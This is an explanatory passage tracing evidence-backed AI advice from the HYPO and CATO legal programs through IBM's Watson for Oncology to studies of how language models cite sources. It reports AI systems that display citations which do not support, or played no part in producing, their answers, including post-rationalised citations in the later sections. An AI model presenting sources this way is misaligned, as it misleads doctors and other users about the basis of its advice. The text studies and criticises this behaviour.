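HYPO first produces an argument for Kawneer, citing *Midland-Ross*, where the company had disclosed its secret to outsiders and lost the case. It then produces a reply for Crown that distinguishes *Midland-Ross*, which means pointing to a difference that makes it a poor guide to this case. The company in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, and Crown had told only 7. The reply also cites *Data General*, where the company won after telling 6,000. HYPO's rebuttal for Kawneer distinguishes *Data General* because those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

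HYPO can also change the facts to show what the argument depends on. If the outsiders in Crown's case had agreed to secrecy, the case would share both the disclosures and the secrecy agreements with *Data General*. That would make *Data General* the closest precedent and give Crown the stronger argument. A lawyer who sees this knows to ask the client whether the shops signed anything.

HYPO ranks one precedent as closer to the new case than another only if the first shares every relevant dimension that the second shares with the new case, and at least one more. Suppose one precedent matches the new case on disclosures and security measures, and another matches it on bribery, development time and a confidentiality agreement. HYPO ranks neither above the other, even though the second shares more dimensions with the new case. It can base a separate argument on each, and leaves the lawyer to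 decide which is better.

HYPO's comparison with precedents gives a lawyer things to check that a proof from a statute does not. The citizenship program shows why Peter qualifies but not how an opponent might attack the result, whereas HYPO sets out the best reply it can find. The lawyer can read the precedents to see whether the facts match, whether the difference would matter to a judge and whether a closer case exists. HYPO can cite only cases that its builders entered, so unlike some legal tools built on language models, it cannot invent one. But if a precedent is missing from its collection, neither side of the argument will include it, and nothing will alert the lawyer.

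In the real dispute, the court also relied on *Midland-Ross* and rejected Crown's claim. Ashley and Rissland offer this as a sign that HYPO's choice was realistic, but the evidence is weak, partly because the Crown case was already in the program's collection. The court also reasoned a little differently, holding that selling the power packs was a public disclosure, which was enough to defeat the claim. On that view, it made no difference that Crown had told 7 outsiders rather than 100, so the reply HYPO generated for Crown would have failed.

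Rissland's group later combined precedents with rules in CABARET, a program for the American tax deduction for a home office. It used rules for the structure of the statute and past cases for terms whose meaning was open to argument.

### CATO and the art of playing down a difference

Ashley later built CATO with Vincent Aleven to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO covered 148 cases and replaced HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. This made cases easier to compare but lost some detail. If the people coding the cases record only that a company disclosed its secret to outsiders, Crown's 7 disclosures look the same as the 100 in *Midland-Ross*. Someone has to decide how many disclosures are enough for the factor to apply, and a lawyer using the program can no longer argue about that number.

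CATO's main addition was a way to argue about whether a difference between cases matters, by grouping the factors under broader headings. Suppose Crown had made no agreement with the outsiders but had kept its designs locked away. Kawneer's lawyer could emphasise the difference from *Data General* by arguing that Crown had left outsiders free to pass the secret on. Crown's lawyer could play it down by arguing that both companies had tried to protect their secrets by different means. Both descriptions are accurate, and a judge would have to decide which one fits the purpose of the law.

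Ashley and Aleven (1997), in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases*, report that an evaluation confirmed that CATO was effective at teaching basic argument skills. The evaluators also had CATO's own answers graded blind. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, CATO was among the best in the class on the test of argument skills but below average at writing a legal memo.

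## Watson: showing evidence beside an answer, from a quiz show to cancer treatment

HYPO could cite a precedent only if its builders had entered the case by hand. In the late 2000s an IBM team led by David Ferrucci built Watson, which searched encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works for evidence. Its first task was to play *Jeopardy!*, a quiz in which wrong answers cost money, so it needed a good estimate of its chance of being right before pressing the buzzer. Ferrucci (2013) recalls watching it beat two human champions in January 2011, after almost four years of work.

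The quiz system could show evidence beside an answer, and that evidence had helped to produce the answer. IBM later sold hospitals a product called Watson for Oncology, which could also show evidence beside an answer but usually had not used it to produce the answer.

### From a clue to a confidence

IBM called the design behind Watson DeepQA. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explain parts of it with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The system worked through such a clue in six steps:

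1. **Question analysis.** It parsed the clue and looked for a word giving the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. It also marked the part that the answer would replace, here "He".
2. **Candidate answers.** It ran several kinds of search and took names and titles from the results, which produced several hundred candidates.
3. **Filtering.** Quick tests, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, cut the list to about 100.
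4. **Evidence.** It searched again with each candidate added to the query. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974".
5. **Scoring.** More than 50 separate programs, called scorers, judged how well the evidence fitted each candidate.
6. **Merging and ranking.** It pooled the scores of equivalent answers, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then combined each answer's scores into a single confidence.

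One scorer counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving rare words more weight. Another looked for long matching sequences, such as the date. Ford and Nixon appear in the same sentence, so these two scorers could hardly separate them. A third compared the grammar and found that Nixon was the person pardoned. Others checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date scorer ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

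No expert set the weights on these scores, as Myers had set the ratings in INTERNIST-1. The team ran the system on questions with known answers, and a learning program found the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The simplest formula of this kind is a weighted sum of the scores s₁ … sₙ:

log odds of being right = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Watson's version had more layers. Separate models combined related scores, another model combined their results, and the weights varied with the kind of question. By 2010 the system was right about 85 per cent of the time when it answered the 70 per cent of questions it was most confident about.

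The weights suited the questions they were trained on. Watson's accuracy was at first 51 per cent on questions from the TREC contest, which have a plainer style. It rose to 67 per cent after the team added components for those questions and retrained the formula.

### What the evidence profile showed

Hundreds of scores are too many for a person to read, so the team grouped them into an evidence profile, a bar chart with headings such as location, popularity and source reliability. Their example is the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". A plain search favoured Bolivia, because news reports had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Watson correctly chose Argentina. In the profile, Argentina trails Bolivia on popularity but leads on location, source reliability and how well the passages match the clue.

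This explanation is useful because it shows the best rival answer and why it lost, which INTERNIST-1's printout did not, and a reader can check the geography in an atlas. The bars also come from the scores that determined the answer, so the chart is more faithful to how Watson chose the answer than an explanation written afterwards.

Each bar in the profile combines several scores, so a middling bar may mean that all the scores were moderate or that they differed sharply. If several scorers used the same sentence, one newspaper's mistake could raise more than one bar. The profile also cannot include an answer that the search didn't find. For about 15 per cent of questions the right answer was not among the top 250 candidates, and for many of those a profile would have compared one wrong answer with another.

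The team could at least measure how often this happened, because quiz questions have agreed answers. For cancer treatment, which has no agreed answers, IBM had to train Watson on something else.

### Where the cancer recommendations came from

In 2012 IBM arranged for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York to train Watson for Oncology. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It showed published studies beside them.

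*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted, reported that the treatment ranking on this screen came entirely from the training MSK doctors gave the program. The program searched the literature, some of which MSK had selected, for studies to accompany the recommendation. A doctor looking at the screen could easily assume that the program had ranked the treatments based on those studies.

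In a later paper with IBM co-authors, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) describe a similar division. They write that a set of training cases served as the system's "source of ground truth", and that the program could search the journals and guidelines for evidence matching the patient.

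The reporters sat in on a training session about bladder cancer with three MSK oncologists and five IBM engineers. The doctors had to decide what the program should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another pointed out that they didn't have a randomised trial to support every decision and couldn't be sure that a treatment without evidence belonged in green. They had to choose a colour anyway, and users would later have seen it without any sign of the doctors' hesitation.

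Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson recommended a taxane for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes, a type of chemotherapy drug, only when it had. The study Watson displayed as evidence found that taxanes helped patients whose cancer *had* reached the lymph nodes. The study was genuine and about the right drug, but it did not support the recommendation for these patients, a mismatch that also occurs when language models cite sources. An MSK doctor may have had a good reason for preferring a taxane, but Kang had no way to find out because the program couldn't show how it had reached its advice.

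An auditor tracing that recommendation would need to know which doctors had trained the program on such patients, when they had done so, and what evidence they had considered. In the 1970s, TEIRESIAS had recorded the author, date and reason for a new rule. The papers on Watson's screen were background reading, but some users mistook them for the source of the advice. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a doctor told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation".

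Most of the training cases were invented. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) draws on internal presentations that Andrew Norden, an IBM deputy health chief, gave in the summer of 2017. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" patients they had made up. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the system needed.

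MSK replied that the team had started with real patients' records, but IBM had found synthetic cases more suitable because treatment changes quickly and old records show what doctors used to do. This argument is reasonable, since the pneumonia records that made asthma look protective show how past care can mislead a program, and MYCIN's rules also came from experts. But customers needed to know that they were buying the opinions of a few specialists. IBM stated on its website in February 2017 that the product analysed patient data against "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 a senior vice-president was still saying that it had taken in all of MSK's historic patients and results.

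### The agreement studies

Researchers had no answer key for cancer treatment, so they mostly tested Watson for Oncology by comparing its advice with the decisions of a tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss each patient's treatment. They called the rate of agreement "concordance".

The best-known study took place at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, where a board of 12 to 15 oncologists had decided on treatment for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016. Researchers ran the same cases through Watson in 2016. Because new treatments had appeared since the original decisions, the board did a blinded second review of the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. The agreement rate rose to 93 per cent, which was the published figure.

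It made sense to allow for newer treatments, but a second review limited to disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. It counts the cases where the board changes its mind in Watson's direction, and misses any agreed cases where the board would also have changed its mind. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) quotes at length the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera, who objected to this step. He also pointed out that the study had left out some breast cancers, and that its doctors had extracted the data in exactly the form that Watson needed.

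The definition of agreement also matters. HMP Global Learning Network reported the study's early results in 2016 as 90 per cent agreement overall, but 80 per cent for cancers that had not spread and 45 per cent for those that had. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both groups that make it up, so the figures must use different definitions of agreement. Such studies usually counted a case as an agreement if the doctors' choice was anywhere in Watson's green or amber lists.

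Rates also varied with the cancer and the country. These figures come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and the Thai column covers past cases from a 2017 study:

| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% | 70% | 79% |
| Lung | 96.4% | 93% | 96.9% |
| Colon | 81% | 90% | – |
| Rectal | 92.7% | 94% | – |
| Cervical | – | 56% | – |

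Results could differ widely even for one cancer in one country. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, found 73.3 per cent agreement on 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital. Cost had been the main reason for disagreement in the earlier Chinese studies. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 59 studies of software that advises on cancer treatment. Agreement ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent in the 26 studies that tested Watson for Oncology.

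### What agreement can prove

Suppose that agreement means choosing the same treatment, and that each treatment is either right or wrong for the patient. When the program and the board agree, they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracy can therefore differ only because of the cases in which they disagree:

difference in accuracy ≤ 1 − agreement rate

If the board is right in 80 per cent of cases and the program agrees with it in 90 per cent, the program is right in somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent. Agreement is therefore some evidence of the program's quality if there is separate evidence that the board is good. Without that evidence, a high agreement rate could mean that both make the same mistakes. Tupasela and Di Nucci worry that this would falsely reassure both doctors and developers. High agreement also limits the program's possible benefit, since a program that agrees with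 the board in 99 per cent of cases can improve the board's accuracy by at most one percentage point. These limits don't hold if an amber option counts as agreement, because the program's first choice may then differ from the board's.

Agreement between doctors and Watson is even weaker evidence when both rely on the same source. Doctors in Taiwan used the same guidelines as American doctors, which partly explains why they agreed with Watson, a program trained in New York. Some hospitals also added their own treatments to Watson. The manager of the Watson program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok said his doctors saw little point in having it repeat what they had just taught it.

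A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 per cent of the time. The advice may well have been better than what the generalists there would have chosen, but that figure doesn't show whether they were right to rely on it.

### Better tests of the same product

Suwanvecho and colleagues paired Watson's green options with the treatments that patients at Bumrungrad had received, disguised which was which, and asked four of the hospital's oncologists to judge both. This way, they did not have to assume that the doctors' original decisions were correct. The design resembles the blinded test of MYCIN, and Edward Shortliffe, who had worked on MYCIN, co-authored the study.

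| Result | Pairs (of 313) |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 166 |
| Both acceptable and about equal | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

Of the 147 pairs it reviewed, the panel rejected the hospital's treatment in 47 (32 per cent) and Watson's in 75 (51 per cent). In one case it thought Watson's chemotherapy too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer. In another it thought both treatments for a rectal cancer were out of date. An ordinary agreement study would have counted the hospital's treatment as right every time.

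The result is less favourable to Watson than the paper's conclusion that Watson's options were "generally consistent" with those of oncologists outside the United States. The study also included only cases for which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed one source of disagreement. However, the panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practices, which gave the hospital's doctors an advantage. The panel also did not review the identical pairs, so it did not count any errors that Watson and the doctors shared.

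In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch team (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery with the Dutch guideline rather than with doctors' decisions. They listed every characteristic that could change the recommendation in either the guideline or Watson, 14 in all. They varied most of these to create 190 artificial patients, entered each one into Watson and checked the advice against the guideline. A case got a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not call for, and an orange flag if Watson only suggested considering it.

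The team gave red flags to 69 cases (36 per cent) and orange flags to 96 (51 per cent), and the other 25 had none. When they compared the same advice with American guidelines, they gave no flags, although milder disagreements remained. This suggests that the flags reflected differences between Dutch and American medicine more than a malfunction. The study did not try to establish which country's advice was better. The percentages also don't predict how often Watson would have departed from the guideline in a Dutch clinic, because the team chose patients to cover the guideline's branches, not to represent a clinic's usual patients.

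For an auditor, this method improves on a sample of real patients because it covers rare combinations, where a doctor is most likely to want advice, and because anyone can repeat it. Keikes and colleagues suggest running the same test patients regularly to catch changes in the recommendations. Tupasela and Di Nucci found that IBM often released new versions and that many published studies did not specify which one was tested.

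A readable system makes disagreements easier to interpret. In one study covered by Wu and colleagues, Oncoguide, a version of the Dutch guideline written as decision trees, agreed with a board on 81 per cent of 109 colorectal cancers. In 92 per cent of the disagreements, the guideline had no recommendation for that patient. By contrast, oncologists in Copenhagen who tried Watson on 31 invented patients and found about a third of its advice seriously flawed had to work out the reasons in discussions with IBM. They blamed American guidelines and a preference for American studies, and the hospital did not adopt the product.

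In *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*, a 2019 interview in The ASCO Post, IBM's Nathan Levitan discussed another study, on whether Watson changed doctors' decisions for 1,000 patients at the Bengaluru hospital. The board changed its decision in 13.6 per cent of cases after seeing Watson's information. It attributed 55 per cent of the changes to evidence for a newer treatment, 30 per cent to a more personalised alternative, and 15 per cent to new insights from patient data and clinical experience.

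This comes closer to what a hospital wants to know, since a program can improve decisions only by changing some of them. But the same hospital's earlier study showed that a board may change its mind whenever it looks at a case twice, so some of the 136 changes might have happened without Watson. The figure also doesn't measure whether the patients did better, and Kang's taxane example suggests that a board could change its decision because of a displayed study that didn't apply to the patient.

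### The unsafe recommendations and the end of the product

STAT reported in July 2018 that Norden's presentations referred to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's specialists and customers had identified. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that patients who are already bleeding seriously should not receive it.

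The presentations also criticised the agreement studies, whose design made "negative findings unlikely". Norden thought a rigorous trial would be risky and "embarrassing at best" for a product already on sale.

MSK said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation had been part of system testing and that no real patient had received it. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. IBM said it had improved the software through 11 releases over the previous year and had added national guidelines. A year later, Levitan described the errors as isolated among tens of thousands of correct recommendations and said IBM's quality checks had caught them before they reached a patient.

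That may be true of the bevacizumab case, since finding such errors is the purpose of testing. But it doesn't explain why customers had complained about advice they received in normal use. A doctor at the Florida hospital, which was helping to promote the product, told IBM that they couldn't use it for most cases. Outsiders also couldn't check Levitan's account without the test records, which IBM had not published.

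The business struggled too. In their own account, *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer*, STAT reporters Ross and Swetlitz describe an internal meeting in 2018 at which an IBM executive admitted that the product had missed its revenue goals and discussed plans to add data from real patients. Levitan said in 2019 that hundreds of hospitals were using Watson for Oncology and its related products, but in 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

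Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to language models. Wu and colleagues list 15 studies, with 10 to 171 patients each, that compare the advice of ChatGPT and similar systems with a tumour board's decisions.

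## How a cited answer is made and checked claim by claim

Watson for Oncology showed Taewoo Kang a real study that did not support its advice for his patients. A language model that cites sources can make the same mistake several times in one answer, because each sentence may need its own source. Researchers therefore divide an answer into claims and compare each one with the passage cited for it.

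### Where errors enter

Suppose a doctor asks such a system how much of an antibiotic to give a patient whose kidney clearance is 24. The system produces its answer in four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. **Search.** Some search programs match words, and others look for similar meaning. A search by meaning can return something close but wrong. When Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, searched for a source on chlorotoxin, a search of this kind returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin.
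2. **Selection.** The system passes only a few passages to the model. It may drop the one with the kidney dose and keep one with the usual dose.
3. **Writing.** The model may add a detail that no passage contains, or turn "may be reduced" into "must be reduced".
4. **Attaching citations.** The model may leave a claim without a citation, cite the wrong passage or name a source that doesn't exist.

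Invented sources are the easiest of these errors to prevent. If the model has to cite retrieved passages by number, a simple program can reject any number that isn't on the list. But the program can't check whether a real passage supports all of the claim, part of it or none of it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's intended use. The usual display of citations often shows only that the source exists.

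In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether cited articles existed and whether they supported the claims citing them. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions and cite articles from memory. In the three reference styles most common in medicine, 61 to 83 per cent of the citations matched an article in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Some of the rest may have been real articles that the matching program missed. Around half of the claims whose citation matched had no support in the article's title or abstract.

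The results were worse when the models had to cite by PubMed number. Every number matched an article, so a program that tested only whether the links worked would have passed every citation. But the articles did not support 96 per cent of GPT-4o's claims and 86 per cent of GPT-5's. For example, GPT-5 cited an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers.

### Citing while writing, or finding a source afterwards

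A system can search first and have the model cite the passages it finds as it writes, or it can have the model write the answer first and then look for a source for each sentence. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that 58 per cent of the methods using outside sources searched first, while 18 per cent searched afterwards.

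Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, and a combination of them, using the 24.6 million documents in PubMed. These are GPT-4o's results on one set of biomedical questions:

| Method | Correct answers | Statements fully supported | Citations that gave some support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | 75.6% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Write first, find sources afterwards | 50.6% | 75.9% | 82.4% |
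| Cite while writing, then search again | 75.6% | 84.5% | 89.4% |

Writing the answer first and searching for sources afterwards produced much better citations but much worse answers. The later search looks for passages that agree with a sentence the model has already written, and in a collection this large it may find one even if the sentence is wrong or irrelevant. A doctor who chose between the first two systems by checking their citations would pick the one that gave wrong answers half the time. On a second set of questions, writing first again produced fewer correct answers, but the difference was smaller (87.7 against 92.6 per cent).

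The combined method kept the better answers and had the best citations, but the sources from its second search played no part in producing the answer, much like the studies Watson for Oncology displayed.

### Scoring the citations

The scores in that table depend on how researchers count. Suppose the answer about the antibiotic makes four statements:

- The kidneys remove this antibiotic from the blood. Passage A establishes this.
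- Below a clearance of 30, the dose is 500 milligrams every 12 hours. Passage B establishes this, but the model also cites passage C, which is about another drug.
- The patient should have the first dose in full, within an hour. Passage D supports the full dose but doesn't mention the hour.
- The doctor should measure kidney function again tomorrow. The model gives no citation.

Suppose also that the model quotes a few words from each passage and misquotes C. The common measures then give these results:

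| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | statements with a citation ÷ all statements | 3/4 = 75% |
| Verbatim match | quotes found word for word in the cited passage ÷ all quotes | 3/4 = 75% |
| Citation recall | statements fully supported by their citations taken together ÷ all statements | 2/4 = 50% |
| Citation precision | citations that support at least part of their statement ÷ all citations | 3/4 = 75% |
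| F₁ | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 60% |
| Strict support | fully supported statements ÷ statements with a matching quote | 2/3 = 67% |
| Lenient support | fully or partly supported statements ÷ statements with a matching quote | 3/3 = 100% |

A vendor and an auditor could truthfully report 100 per cent and 50 per cent support for this same answer, depending on whether they counted partial support and whether they included statements with no citation in the total. Anyone comparing two systems needs to know both choices for each system.

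None of these measures accounts for which statement matters most. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which tell the reader nothing new, and none on "three months".

The measures also ignore the quality of the source. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, point out that a science-fiction film script can support a statement about inertia as fully as a physics book. They had people rate citations from 1 to 5, taking into account any better passages the model could have cited. For whole answers, a common automatic measure of recall correlated at only 0.22 with these ratings. Their own measure, which uses all the retrieved passages, reached 0.67.

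### From 658 claims to 244

Of the studies surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues, 43 per cent cited whole documents and 40 per cent cited paragraphs. A doctor checking such a citation still has to find the relevant sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could save doctors this work by putting a short, exact quote beside every claim.

A language model wrote 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, three from each of 74 subsections. Some asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss a treatment. Another model chose the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all 14 models under test received the same sections. The chosen sections included the subsection the question was based on about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent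 for the top five results of a word-matching search.

Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences. The researchers treated every sentence that made a checkable clinical statement as one claim. A program tested whether each quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences such as capital letters. A judge, itself a language model, then read the claim and its quotes and decided whether the quotes supported every point. The table follows the claims of Anthropic's claude-opus-5, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini:

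| | claude-opus-5 | gpt-5.4 | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 658 | 536 | 570 |
| With a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 49.6% |
| With a matching quote | 645 (98.0%) | 527 (98.3%) | 207 (36.3%) |
| At least partly supported | 643 (97.7%) | 527 (98.3%) | 181 (31.8%) |
| Fully supported | 244 (37.1%) | 405 (75.6%) | 75 (13.2%) |
| Fully supported, or support found by a fresh search | 560 (85.1%) | 497 (92.7%) | 167 (29.3%) |

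Most of the small model's claims failed early in the check because it tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and the researchers credited a citation only to the nearest claim before it. If they had credited each citation to the five claims before it, the model's coverage would have been 86 per cent. The strict rule is still reasonable, because a reader who finds five citations after a paragraph can't tell which one belongs to which claim.

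Claude-opus-5 copied its quotes accurately but often quoted too little. In one answer it recommended low-dose aspirin to a pregnant woman from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting date. Of the 401 claims that had a matching quote but not full support, 347 added an unsupported detail like this. Most of the others were stronger than the guideline, for instance by replacing "may consider" with "should". The judge found no quote that contradicted its claim.

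Zhang and colleagues then had the judge model search the guideline sections again for the missing details. It found them for 316 more of claude-opus-5's 658 claims, raising the number supported from 244 (37 per cent) to 560 (85 per cent). Most of the claims that failed the first check therefore failed because the quotes were incomplete, not because the guidelines lacked the details. A doctor with two minutes can still confirm only 244 claims from the screen. Confirming another 316 would require searching the guideline, which the quotes were supposed to make unnecessary.

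### Why the models differed, and how firm the figures are

Claude-opus-5 wrote longer sentences than gpt-5.4, and longer sentences usually have more points to support. But it also did worse on claims of similar length. The quotes fully supported 59 per cent of its claims under 25 words, compared with 81 per cent of gpt-5.4's. With gpt-5.4's mix of short, medium and long claims, claude-opus-5's strict support rate would have risen from 38 to about 45 per cent, still far below gpt-5.4's 77 per cent.

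The instructions also contributed, because the researchers had asked for a "short" quote. When they asked instead for a quote that supported every point, the share of all claims with full support rose from 37 to 54 per cent for claude-opus-5 and from 76 to 88 per cent for gpt-5.4. A hospital could get much of this improvement by changing one sentence in its instructions. Chance also had some effect. In two repeat runs with the original instructions, claude-opus-5 scored about 43 per cent, so the published 37 per cent was the lowest of its three results.

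The judge model was somewhat harsh. Two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts; one agreed with it on 91 per cent of them and the other on 89 per cent. Whenever they disagreed, the judge had rated the claim lower. They thought that 4 or 5 of the 30 claims it rated partly supported were fully supported. If the same proportion of claude-opus-5's partly supported claims were fully supported, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37 to about 46 per cent. Two other judge models gave different scores but also put gpt-5.4 far ahead.

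The questions were easier to answer than those in ordinary practice because their writer worked from the guideline text, so the guidelines were known to contain the answers. A doctor may ask about a patient whom no guideline covers. The study also tested only whether the quotes supported the claims, not whether the claims were correct.

### How well automatic judges agree with physicians

Physicians' time is expensive, so most large studies of citations rely on a model as judge. Researchers often report how far the judge agrees with people as Cohen's kappa:

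κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. The judge in the study of 14 models had a kappa of 0.86 with one author and 0.81 with the other.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, collects models' answers and checks each statement against the web page it cites. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), tested five models on 1,200 questions. In that version, GPT-4 did the checking and agreed with a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

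That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many sources each side accepted. If the doctors and GPT-4 each accepted 80 per cent of the sources, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.63.

According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, SourceCheckup found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. A single unsupported statement is enough to fail a response, so the share of unsupported statements can be lower than the share of failed responses. For example, if each statement had a 95 per cent chance of support, independently of the others, a response with ten statements would fail 40 per cent of the time.

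Wang and colleagues found weaker agreement when they compared eight automatic judges with medical doctors. The best judge had a kappa of 0.62 with the doctors on whether citations fully supported a statement, compared with 0.83 between doctors. On whether a single citation gave any support, the figures were 0.54 and 0.66. GPT-4o reached only about 0.41 on both questions, and two small models built for medical inference scored below 0.26, so training a model for medicine doesn't guarantee that it will judge citations well. The doctors' disagreement also limits how precise any score can be, especially where support is partial.

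Jin and colleagues built Med-V1 to do such checking with little computing power. It is a language model with three billion parameters, small enough to run on large numbers of documents. They trained it on 1.5 million pairs of claims and articles that larger models had labelled. On 14,274 test pairs, it was correct about 73 per cent of the time, roughly the same as GPT-5.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of the model's errors and attributed 68 of them to disputable labels or badly worded claims. Its true accuracy may therefore be higher than 73 per cent. But the annotators could see the model's reasoning, which may have made them more willing to accept its answers.

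Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 cited statements from human-written clinical guidelines. It flagged roughly 5 per cent as contradicting their source. Annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed the contradiction in 32. One guideline said that exercise before a knee replacement had improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit.

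Med-V1 raised two false alarms for every confirmed error, so its verdict alone is not enough reason to correct a guideline. It is more useful for choosing which statements an expert should read first. The review doesn't show how many errors Med-V1 missed, because the annotators looked only at statements it had flagged.

### A supporting source may not be where the claim came from

Even a perfect check of whether a passage supports a claim could not show whether the model had used the passage. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?". A model answers Berlin and cites a document that contains this answer. It may have taken the answer from the document, or produced it from its training and then cited a document that agreed, and the text and citation would be identical in both cases.

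Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Post-rationalisation is when a model produces the answer from memory and then looks for a matching document. A system that searches for sources after writing can't produce faithful citations under this definition, however well the sources support the text.

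When a guideline changes, a hospital may care whether the model took an antibiotic dose from the retrieved passage or from its training. Replacing the passage should change the answer if the dose came from there, but a model relying on its training may keep giving the old dose. XPLAIN's explanations changed together with its program, but a cited passage and the model's answer are not guaranteed to change together.

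To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked the question again. They concluded that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

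Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, because a model might have cited the altered passage anyway:

effect of the added words = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

One version of the test added words to passages the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited 79 to 90 per cent of these altered passages, but it cited 100 per cent in the control, without the added words, so the high rate is not evidence that the words attracted citations. In the main version, which used uncited passages, the control rate was zero. There, the added words attracted the citation for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. Three models that other researchers had trained further, by rewarding correct answers, did no better overall.

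Khan and Bhuyan describe about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful. But they measured how often a few copied words could make the model cite a passage, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may have used the Ledger article the first time. The test also doesn't show that the citations that stayed in place were faithful, since a model could answer from memory and still cite the best match. The copied words also gave the altered passage a little real support. The test does show that a citation can move to a different source while the answer stays the same.

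### What happens inside a model when it cites

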